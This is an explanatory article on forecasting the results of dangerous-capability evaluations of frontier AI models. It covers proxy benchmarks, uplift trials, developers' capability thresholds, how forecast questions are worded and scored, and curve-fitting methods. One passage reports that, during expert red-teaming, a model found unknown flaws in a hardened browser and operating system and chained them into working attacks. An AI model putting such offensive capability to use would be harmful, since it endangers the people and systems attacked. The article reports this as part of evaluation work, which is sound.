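# Forecasting dangerous-capability evaluation results for frontier models

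## What is being predicted, and why anyone needs to know in advance

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier models") run these tests during development and again before release. Government institutes and independent research groups also run their own tests. Forecasters predict, before a test is run and often before the model exists, what the score will be, when a model will reach a given score, or what the developer will conclude.

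Most of the tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, or AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Among the CBRN tests, biology gets the most attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. Nuclear weapons are a special case because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

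### Kinds of test

Evaluators can't test the harm itself, so they use safer substitutes. The cheapest is a proxy benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks that stands in for a hazardous ability. For instance, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer security, while LAB-Bench covers practical biology research tasks. Developers can run the same benchmark on every new model, which gives forecasters more comparable scores to work with than any other kind of evaluation does. But a model may know the answers and still be of little use to someone doing the work.

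Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, reached this point in 2026, when an OpenAI model called Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI also worried that some of the material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

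Expert red-teaming costs more than a question set but is much closer to the real threat. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, or have it attack a realistic target, and then judge what it achieved. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. However, the result depends partly on the experts' judgement, and the next model may face different experts and a different target.

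An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. The organisers give the task to one group with the model and to another without it, then compare the results. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the biological version, in which novices attempt a safe simulation of the main steps of an attack. Such a trial needs enough participants to detect a real effect, and it takes far longer than a benchmark run.

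Developers usually begin with cheap tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that scores below an older model already judged safe may need no further testing. If it scores higher, evaluators check whether it provides a skill that experts consider a bottleneck for attackers. If no bottleneck remains, they may simulate the whole threat. In practice, the stages often overlap.

### Capability thresholds

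A capability threshold is a level of hazardous ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle as an if-then commitment, under which a company should introduce stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed frameworks based on this principle from the twelve companies that had published them. California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

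OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's latest published definitions of its two capability levels. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. "Severe" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, currently defined in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026.

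| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Meet a High security standard, and have misuse safeguards ready before release |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
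| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a biological threat unaided | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
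| Anthropic CB-1 (known weapons) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons of catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" package of content filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic CB-2 (novel weapons) | Substitutes for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses |

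Much of a threshold's meaning depends on its qualifications. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of an event at least comparable to COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A forecaster who had assigned a probability to CB-2 in April might reasonably have wanted to reconsider it after the revision.

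Neither company attaches a score to any row of the table. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests, but a score above one of them only suggests that a model may have reached the capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for red-teaming or outside studies before it advises the company's leadership. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive.

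OpenAI's definitions may soon change too. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in mid-August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the rewrite was under way. When OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical two weeks later, it used almost exactly the 2025 wording.

### Reading a result

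Every score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. According to its public log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Either omission can lower a model's score without any change in its underlying ability.

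Much of the testers' work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. A scaffold that runs the model's code and returns the output lets it search for a software flaw by trial and error, whereas in a bare chat window it can only describe how it would search. A model may also do better with more inference compute, the computation it uses while answering rather than during training. OpenAI tests with its strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method. Forecasting a score therefore also means predicting how much effort testers will put into getting the model to perform well.

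Some evaluations, called rule-out tests, are informative mainly when the model does badly, because a low score is evidence that it has not reached a threshold. Suppose experts agree that a novice could not make a certain weapon without help troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that fails a set of troubleshooting questions is unlikely to provide that help. If the model passes, that evidence of safety is gone, but the result does not show that a novice using the model would succeed. OpenAI likewise says that passing its own tests does not establish that a model has reached the threshold.

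Developers sometimes can neither rule out a dangerous capability nor show that a model has it. They often respond with a precautionary designation, treating the model as past a threshold because the evidence cannot exclude it. OpenAI's Astra was in this position for most of August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened its controls in response. After further tests, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the definition of Critical. By contrast, OpenAI had determined that its earlier models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category.

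### Why the result comes too late

A developer can only test a model that exists, and testing early versions is of limited help because a benchmark may reveal little about a model before its later rounds of training. Developers can get some earlier warning by tracking how well a model predicts scientific text during training, but this falls far short of showing whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work.

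The protections are slow to build. The planned ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic described in October 2024 included conversation filters, vetting of trusted customers, controls on hardware purchasing, physical security sweeps and a rule that several people must approve access to the model itself. Much of this takes months of engineering, purchasing and hiring, so a company that starts only after a bad test result will have to delay the model or release it without adequate protection.

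OpenAI has had both early and late notice. In June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology, it described the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was preparing. With Astra, the public warning came much later in the process. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion the previous night, based on evaluations from "the past few days", and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new security requirements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported later that month that a significant number of research workloads were still on hold. The case is evidence of the disruption short notice causes, but it may not show a failed prediction, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had forecast the result.

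Building the strongest safeguards early would partly remove the need for forecasting, but it also has drawbacks. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. The case for acting early is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which is a poor way to manage the risk of an engineered pandemic.

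### Four targets, and the people who aim at them

People who talk about "forecasting dangerous capabilities" may have any of four quite different predictions in mind:

- A benchmark score on a given date, for example the best result that any public model will have achieved on WMDP by the end of next year. The answer is a number.
- The date on which a model first reaches a given score. This is the same curve read along the other axis, but the errors behave differently. If scores are rising by two points a month, a ten-point misjudgement of the score moves the date by five months. At half a point a month it moves the date by twenty.
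- The result of an uplift trial, such as the difference in success rate between the group with the model and the group without it. Here the forecaster has to predict people as well as software: how skilled the participants are, how long they persist, and how well the comparison group manages with a search engine.
- A developer's declaration that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a decision by a company. Test scores feed into it, along with expert opinion, the wording of the policy and the company's appetite for precaution.

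The declaration is the hardest of these for outsiders to predict. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what the companies will decide. The scores reflect companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do, but outside forecasters have little other evidence.

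The people and organizations that make these forecasts know different things. Domain experts such as virologists and security researchers understand the hazardous task, though they may not follow AI progress closely. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus collect and combine estimates from anyone who registers. Research groups extrapolate from published scores, and government institutes may be able to test a model before its public release.

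Developers know the most, because they can see their own unreleased models and training plans. OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), listed forecasting among its purposes, and the 2025 version commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, included a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a template framework it drew mainly from the European Code of Practice. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from the next threshold. Developers that forecast whether a threshold will be declared crossed are also predicting their own decision.

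## Writing a question that can be settled, and scoring the answer

People can check a forecast only if its author has set rules in advance for what counts as being right. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria, and they "resolve" a question by applying them after the forecast's date has passed. "Will AI soon help people make biological weapons?" has no such rules, so two people with opposite forecasts could look at the same events and both claim to have been right.

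Much of the practical experience with such questions comes from one online survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes how 421 people predicted AI test scores and changes in OpenAI's risk levels over a year. Some of the survey's questions worked well, but others had problems that better wording could have prevented.

### What the wording has to fix

- Which models count. The question can cover any model at all, only models that the public can use, or only one company's. A developer's unreleased model may be well ahead of anything on sale.
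- The date, and what has to happen by then. A company may test a model in November and publish the result in January. The survey's organisers asked what OpenAI would have *reported* by 31 December 2025, so a later publication would not have counted.
- The version of the test. For Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, Binksmith and colleagues tied the question to the tasks in the original paper of August 2024, in case the benchmark's creators later swapped some out.
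- The scaffold and the inference compute, including the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, the organisers accepted only one attempt per problem, because working engineers don't have the hidden tests that would tell them which of five attempts was right. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they accepted the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the whole run cost less than paying human experts.
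- Who runs the test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI's own testing of its o3 model. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%. The year's improvement was therefore either 17 points or 22.
- Whether safeguards are on. A model that refuses to answer will score badly whatever it knows. The survey asked for OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" level, the one the company assigns before it adds protections.
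- What counts if nobody publishes a result. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the score that settled it covered only five. It also came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks that two newer models might have done better if anyone had tested them.
- Who decides. Lifland, who made the survey's resolution decisions and chose its scoring method, also submitted forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

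Suppose someone wants to know how well AI models will handle troubleshooting in a biology laboratory, as measured by a particular question set. A usable question might be: "What is the highest score on version 1.0 of this question set that the developer or a government institute will publish by 31 March 2028, for a model on public sale by 31 December 2027? The model must have one attempt per question, no web access and refusals disabled. If neither publishes a qualifying score, the question is void." The wording is awkward, but two people who disagree about AI could quickly agree on the answer.

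Each condition that makes a question more precise, though, also makes it less likely that anyone will run exactly that test. And to forecast the best *published* score, people have to predict what companies will disclose as well as what models can do. Some of the survey's respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because such scores would suggest dangerous hacking ability and invite scrutiny. These respondents might therefore have forecast a low score even if they thought the models could achieve a high one.

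### Three ways to lose a question

The survey's organisers asked whether OpenAI would report a High level of risk for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each graded from low to critical, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, removed it, so the forecast cannot be scored. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

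That update could have made the other three risk questions impossible to settle as well. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions were both about reaching Medium. They could still be settled only because OpenAI had reported Medium levels for two products, Deep Research and o3-mini, before it abolished the grade.

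The CBRN question was harder to settle. OpenAI kept biological and chemical risks together as a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, so "CBRN" no longer had its own level. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would resolve the question as ambiguous. In Epoch AI's later account of the results, written with the survey's organisers, it is listed as a Yes. Both resolutions are defensible, because OpenAI never reported a High score on CBRN under the old scale but arguably did report what the question was really about.

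A fallback clause would have helped, but the choice of clause changes what people are forecasting. If a discontinued category counts as No, respondents also have to predict company policy. Voiding the question avoids this but discards the forecasts. The organisers could instead ask a panel to judge the models against the old definition, which preserves the original question but requires trusting the panel. This is still a problem because OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, as Constantin reported.

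A benchmark can also change while people are waiting for the result. OSWorld tests whether a model can carry out everyday computer tasks, such as duplicating slides in a presentation. The survey asked for "the best performance on OSWorld" by the end of 2025 without specifying a version. In July the benchmark's creators replaced it in place with a version that addressed more than 300 reported problems, as XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes. Some websites had changed their layout or begun blocking automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring scripts rejected correct solutions.

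These repairs were sensible, but they make it hard to say how much the models improved during the year. If a task was impossible in January and possible in August, scores can rise without any change in ability. Accounts also differ on how much the benchmark changed. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the scoring scripts, to keep scores comparable, and edited task descriptions only when necessary. Epoch AI found that the July release had updated most of the instructions, and that the maintainers had since changed about another 10%. Roughly a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, whose owners can make a task harder or impossible at any time.

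Epoch AI first gave the final OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The human average on the original tasks was 72.4%, so the correction alone moved AI from clearly below the human figure to just above it. The comparison is also unreliable, because the people and the models did not attempt the same set of tasks.

Tying the question to the January version, as the organisers did with Cybench, would have kept the benchmark fixed. But once the maintainers promote a new version, testers may stop running the old one. A careful question writer therefore names a version and specifies which later version to use if nobody reports results on the original.

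The third failure was that respondents did not all see the same information. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of that period, and the organisers updated the reference scores. People who answered the FrontierMath question early saw a best score of 2%, while those who answered later saw 24%. AI Futures Project counted 138 forecasters who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it.

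The early group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low before 2025 began, and the later group's median turned out too high. The pooled median was 40%, very close to the final 40.7%. Some of that accuracy came from how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement, so it is weak evidence of how well either group understood the trend.

Other reference scores were also flawed. The organisers gave respondents 35% as the best Cybench result because they didn't know that the US government's AI institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI lists o3's 71.7% as the updated baseline, although the organisers wrote in May that this score was the best of five attempts and broke their one-attempt rule. Organisers can limit the effect of such problems by freezing the background material, recording when each person answered, and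 scoring people only against others who had the same information. AI Futures Project did give separate rankings for people who answered before and after o3.

### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (p − o)²

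Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event as she sees it, but she can reduce the other term to zero by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Using the distance between *p* and *o* without squaring it would not be proper, because someone who believed 60% would get a better expected score by announcing 100%.

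The logarithmic score is also proper:

L = −ln(p) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Again, lower is better, though some forecasting sites reverse the sign. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 1% chance of appearing, another gives it 0.1%, and it appears, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful when a government's preparations depend on whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. But anyone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Organisers often prevent this by not accepting forecasts of 0% or 100%.

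### Scoring a range

Forecasts of benchmark scores usually come as a best guess with a range around it. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Coverage measures how often such ranges work:

coverage = intervals that contain the true value ÷ all intervals

Over many separate questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the actual result about 80% of the time. Coverage far below that means the forecaster is overconfident, and coverage far above it means the intervals are too wide. Forecasters can easily game coverage with uninformative intervals, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains a benchmark score.

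The share of intervals that contain the outcome is also easy to misread. On Cybench, 70.0% of the 130 valid intervals in the AI 2025 survey contained the final score. These are 130 people's answers to one question with one outcome, so they are much weaker evidence of mild overconfidence than 130 independent results would be. If models' hacking ability had improved a little less that year, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the score. Judging calibration properly requires many questions whose answers don't all depend on the same events.

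A quantile score rewards ranges that are both narrow and right. The forecaster gives several quantiles, such as the value she thinks the result has a 10% chance of falling below, the median, and the value it has a 90% chance of falling below. For a quantile at level *τ* (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), with forecast *x* and true result *y*, the penalty is

τ(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

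So a result far above someone's 90% quantile costs her nine times as much per point as a result below it. Adding the penalties gives the total. Here are two invented forecasters who agree on the median but not on how sure to be:

| Forecaster | 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Penalty if the result is 60 | Penalty if the result is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 50, 60, 70 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 10 + 9 = 22 |
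| Cautious | 35, 60, 85 | 2.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 5 | 4.5 + 10 + 0.5 = 15 |

The confident forecaster scores better when the result lands on the median and worse when it falls outside their range. Coverage over the same two results would show only that the cautious forecaster's range contained both and the confident forecaster's contained one.

### A worked example with three questions

Epoch AI counts three of the survey's four risk questions as having resolved yes. The table gives the median probability for each, with scores calculated from the formulas above.

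| OpenAI risk level | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| CBRN, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Mean | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |
| Answering 50% every time | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

On both measures, the survey did slightly worse than answering 50% every time would have, almost entirely because of CBRN.

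The respondents could have scored worse than the coin-flipper even if their probabilities were exactly right. Suppose they were, and the three events were independent. Five of the eight possible combinations of outcomes would still give a mean Brier score worse than the coin-flipper's 0.25, and those five have a combined probability of about 40%. The score therefore doesn't show that the respondents lacked insight.

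The events were also not independent. All three concerned one company's models in one year, and that company judged them under one framework. Epoch AI notes that cybersecurity and autonomy both depend heavily on coding and computer use, so an improvement in coding could raise both levels at once. Three correlated questions provide less evidence than three independent ones, and perhaps not much more than one.

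The verdict also depends on decisions that have nothing to do with forecasting skill. If the CBRN question is treated as ambiguous, as the organisers first said it was, it is excluded and the mean Brier score falls to 0.141, which looks respectable. The lost persuasion question could also have changed the verdict. With a forecast of 40%, a No would have lowered the four-question mean to 0.233, better than the coin-flipper's score, and a Yes would have raised it to 0.283.

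### How many people stand behind a number

The survey's organisers also put their questions on Metaculus, where anyone can look up and quote a "community prediction". The number of people forecasting varies a good deal between questions. On 8 July 2025, the prediction for the CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), was 40%, with a range of 25% to 65%, based on forecasts from nine people. The median of nine forecasts is the fifth-highest, so one or two new forecasters can shift it noticeably.

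By 16 July 2026 the forecast on the same question had dropped to 10%, and Metaculus still showed no resolution more than six months after the scheduled date. If the answer is Yes, the earlier 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the 10% forecast gets 0.81, which is worse even though the later forecasters had more information. But they may have been reading the question literally. OpenAI had stopped giving CBRN a score in April 2025, which made a Yes nearly impossible on a strict reading. In that case the drop to 10% reflects a judgement about the question's wording rather than about what the models could do.

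The companion questions drew just as few forecasters. The cybersecurity question had eight on 6 July 2026 and the autonomy question had six on 24 August. Metaculus had resolved both as Yes. The persuasion question was still unresolved on 6 July 2026, with a forecast of 15%. In an early, undated listing, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, that forecast was 50%. It had moved 18 percentage points in a week, with four people taking part.

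The most precise-looking forecast has the least support. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) covers OpenAI's levels for biological and chemical risk. On 2 October 2025, the published dates were based on one forecaster's predictions: 14 April 2026 for High and 16 August 2027 for Critical.

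## Extrapolating scores from earlier models

Instead of relying on the opinions of nine people, a forecaster can extrapolate from the scores of earlier models. She plots those scores against time or the amount of computation used to train each model, fits a curve, and reads off the score at the date or amount of computation in question. This takes little work, and anyone with the same data can check it. However, it assumes that progress will continue at its past rate, and that assumption made forecasts too low on tests of hacking ability in 2025 and 2026.

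### Why the curve is S-shaped

A straight line is a poor fit for a test score because it eventually passes 100%. Scores also tend to rise slowly while a benchmark is too hard for nearly every model, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Forecasters therefore usually fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0 the curve stands at 50%, at z = 2 it stands at 88%, and at z = 4 it stands at 98%. Turning the formula round gives

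z = ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the score. This quantity is the log-odds of the score. Fitting a sigmoid amounts to assuming that the log-odds rise in a straight line. A model that improves from 50% to 73% has gained one unit of log-odds, and so has a model that improves from 88% to 95%.

The forecaster also has to choose the curve's maximum. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in the most detailed public exercise of this kind, set it at 100% for almost every benchmark. The exception was RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution and models can score higher. Pimpale and colleagues estimated its maximum at 1.67, while Epoch AI averaged the estimated limits of the seven tasks and got 1.82. The choice matters most when scores are already high. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that all the models it had run, taken together, had solved only 87% of the problems.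 If the remaining problems are faulty or nearly impossible, a curve with a maximum of 100% will predict scores that are too high.

### One step from date to score

The simplest method goes straight from an input to the score:

y = σ(ax + b)

Here *y* is the score and *x* is either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training computation. The number *a* sets how fast the log-odds rise, and *b* sets the starting level. The forecaster finds the values of *a* and *b* that best match past results and then enters a future date.

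Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% at the start of 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. The log-odds rose from −1.39 to −0.41, a gain of 0.98 in a year. The same gain each year gives 64% at the start of 2026, 83% in 2027 and 93% in 2028. A straight line through the same two scores gives 60%, 80% and 100%. The two methods differ by at most 4 percentage points in the first two years, so a short forecast depends much more on the slope than on the choice of curve.

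People usually want to know about the best model, so Pimpale and colleagues fitted the one-step curve only to models that were at the frontier when they came out, meaning that no earlier model had a higher score. This keeps mediocre models from lowering the curve, but it leaves few points to fit.

### Why training computation wasn't enough

Training computation looks like the better input, since it is a cause of progress and the calendar isn't. Researchers had also had great success in predicting from it, though what they predicted was training loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. A widely used formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

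L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of text it learns from, and *E* is a loss that no model can get below. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs and use them to predict the loss of a much larger run.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasted the well-established scaling laws for training loss with a much less conclusive literature on predicting scores on tests of specific abilities, which governments and companies need to anticipate.

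Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are marked. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30% and the most probable wrong answer 35%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it still gets the question wrong. If it had given that wrong answer 25% instead, it would have got the question right. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which can't be determined from the loss on the right answer.

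Long tasks are also hard to extrapolate because steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the overall result. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model must get all of them right, with no chance to fix mistakes, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues for the point that many apparent jumps in ability depend on how the task is scored, and that progress can be abrupt on one measure but smooth on another. For hazardous abilities, this is a reason to record how far a model gets through a simulated attack as well as whether it finishes.

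Later work mostly avoided the problem. Owen had already found in 2024 that computation predicts average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual tasks. The same year, Ruan and colleagues inferred a model's general ability from its scores on several benchmarks and used that to predict its scores on others. Sloth, a method from December 2024, made predictions for new families of models if someone had already tested a smaller model in the family. This works well for a developer that has a small model and is training a large one, but it is less useful to an outsider trying to forecast results for a family that doesn't exist yet.

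Compute has also become harder to use as a predictor for practical reasons. Most frontier developers no longer publish how much they use. Companies often train small models for longer than would otherwise be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, so raw totals aren't comparable. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the least compute that could have reached the same loss. But their totals left out later rounds of training and inference compute, which had begun to matter a great deal by the end of 2024. Release date is a crude proxy for all these influences.

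### Adding a step

Two-step methods put a measure of general capability between the input and the score. The forecaster first fits a line, then a sigmoid:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The line predicts the general capability, *z*, of the best models on date *x*, and the sigmoid converts *z* into a score on the benchmark of interest.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general capability. One is the first principal component of many benchmark scores, which is the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. Ruan and colleagues had found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats.

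The principal component of benchmark scores stops being informative once those benchmarks are saturated. Elo ratings can keep rising, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool, which may be quite different by the forecast date.

It isn't obvious why the extra step should help. Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives

y = σ(ecx + ed + f)

which is a sigmoid in *x*, the same shape as the one-step curve. The gain has to come from the data. A one-step forecast uses only the frontier models that somebody has run on that particular benchmark. In the two-step version, the line can draw on every frontier model with a rating, and the sigmoid can draw on weaker models too, on the assumption that general capability translates into a score in the same way for all of them. That is a real advantage for hazardous abilities, where published results are scarce. It becomes a liability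 if developers start training specifically for the skill in question, because a model could then improve at hacking much faster than its general rating suggests.

### Trying the methods on past models

To see which method worked best, Pimpale and colleagues tested each one on 38 models with known scores on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the earliest group and predicted the scores of the second. They then added the second group to the data, predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the root mean squared error for frontier models, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. An error of 0.1 is roughly ten percentage points.

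| Route to the score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting the principal component from the date, and then the score from the principal component, cut the error by about a third compared with predicting the score from the date alone. But an intermediate step didn't always help, and predicting the score from computation through Elo was the worst of the six methods. For their actual forecasts, the researchers used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from the date and then the score from Elo, because nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating and many lack the benchmark results needed for the principal component.

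The differences between the better methods may not mean much. Each group contained only a few frontier models, and some of the test periods were as short as two months, whereas the forecasts that followed extended nearly a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods. The six benchmarks covered tasks such as exam questions, mathematics and following instructions. None required a model to work through a long task with tools, as a hacking test does.

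### The forecasts for January 2026

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the researchers ran 17 models with a simple scaffold that provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). They fitted curves to these results to make a low-elicitation forecast. For a high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had worked harder to get good performance. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results for eight models. METR hadn't put much work into elicitation, so the researchers made only a low-elicitation forecast for that benchmark.

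| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025, as given by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

The high-elicitation column is the fair comparison, since Epoch AI was looking for the best published score. Its forecasts were 16 points too low on Cybench and 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. (The study's introduction gives 85% for SWE-bench Verified, which would make the error 4 points.) RE-Bench is hard to judge because the forecast was for models with limited elicitation and the result came from different tasks, so an unknown part of the gap reflects effort and task selection rather than the quality of the curve.

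Others also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, including the median respondent to the AI 2025 survey. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5% and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. So forecasts that year were not generally too low, even on tests of closely related computing skills.

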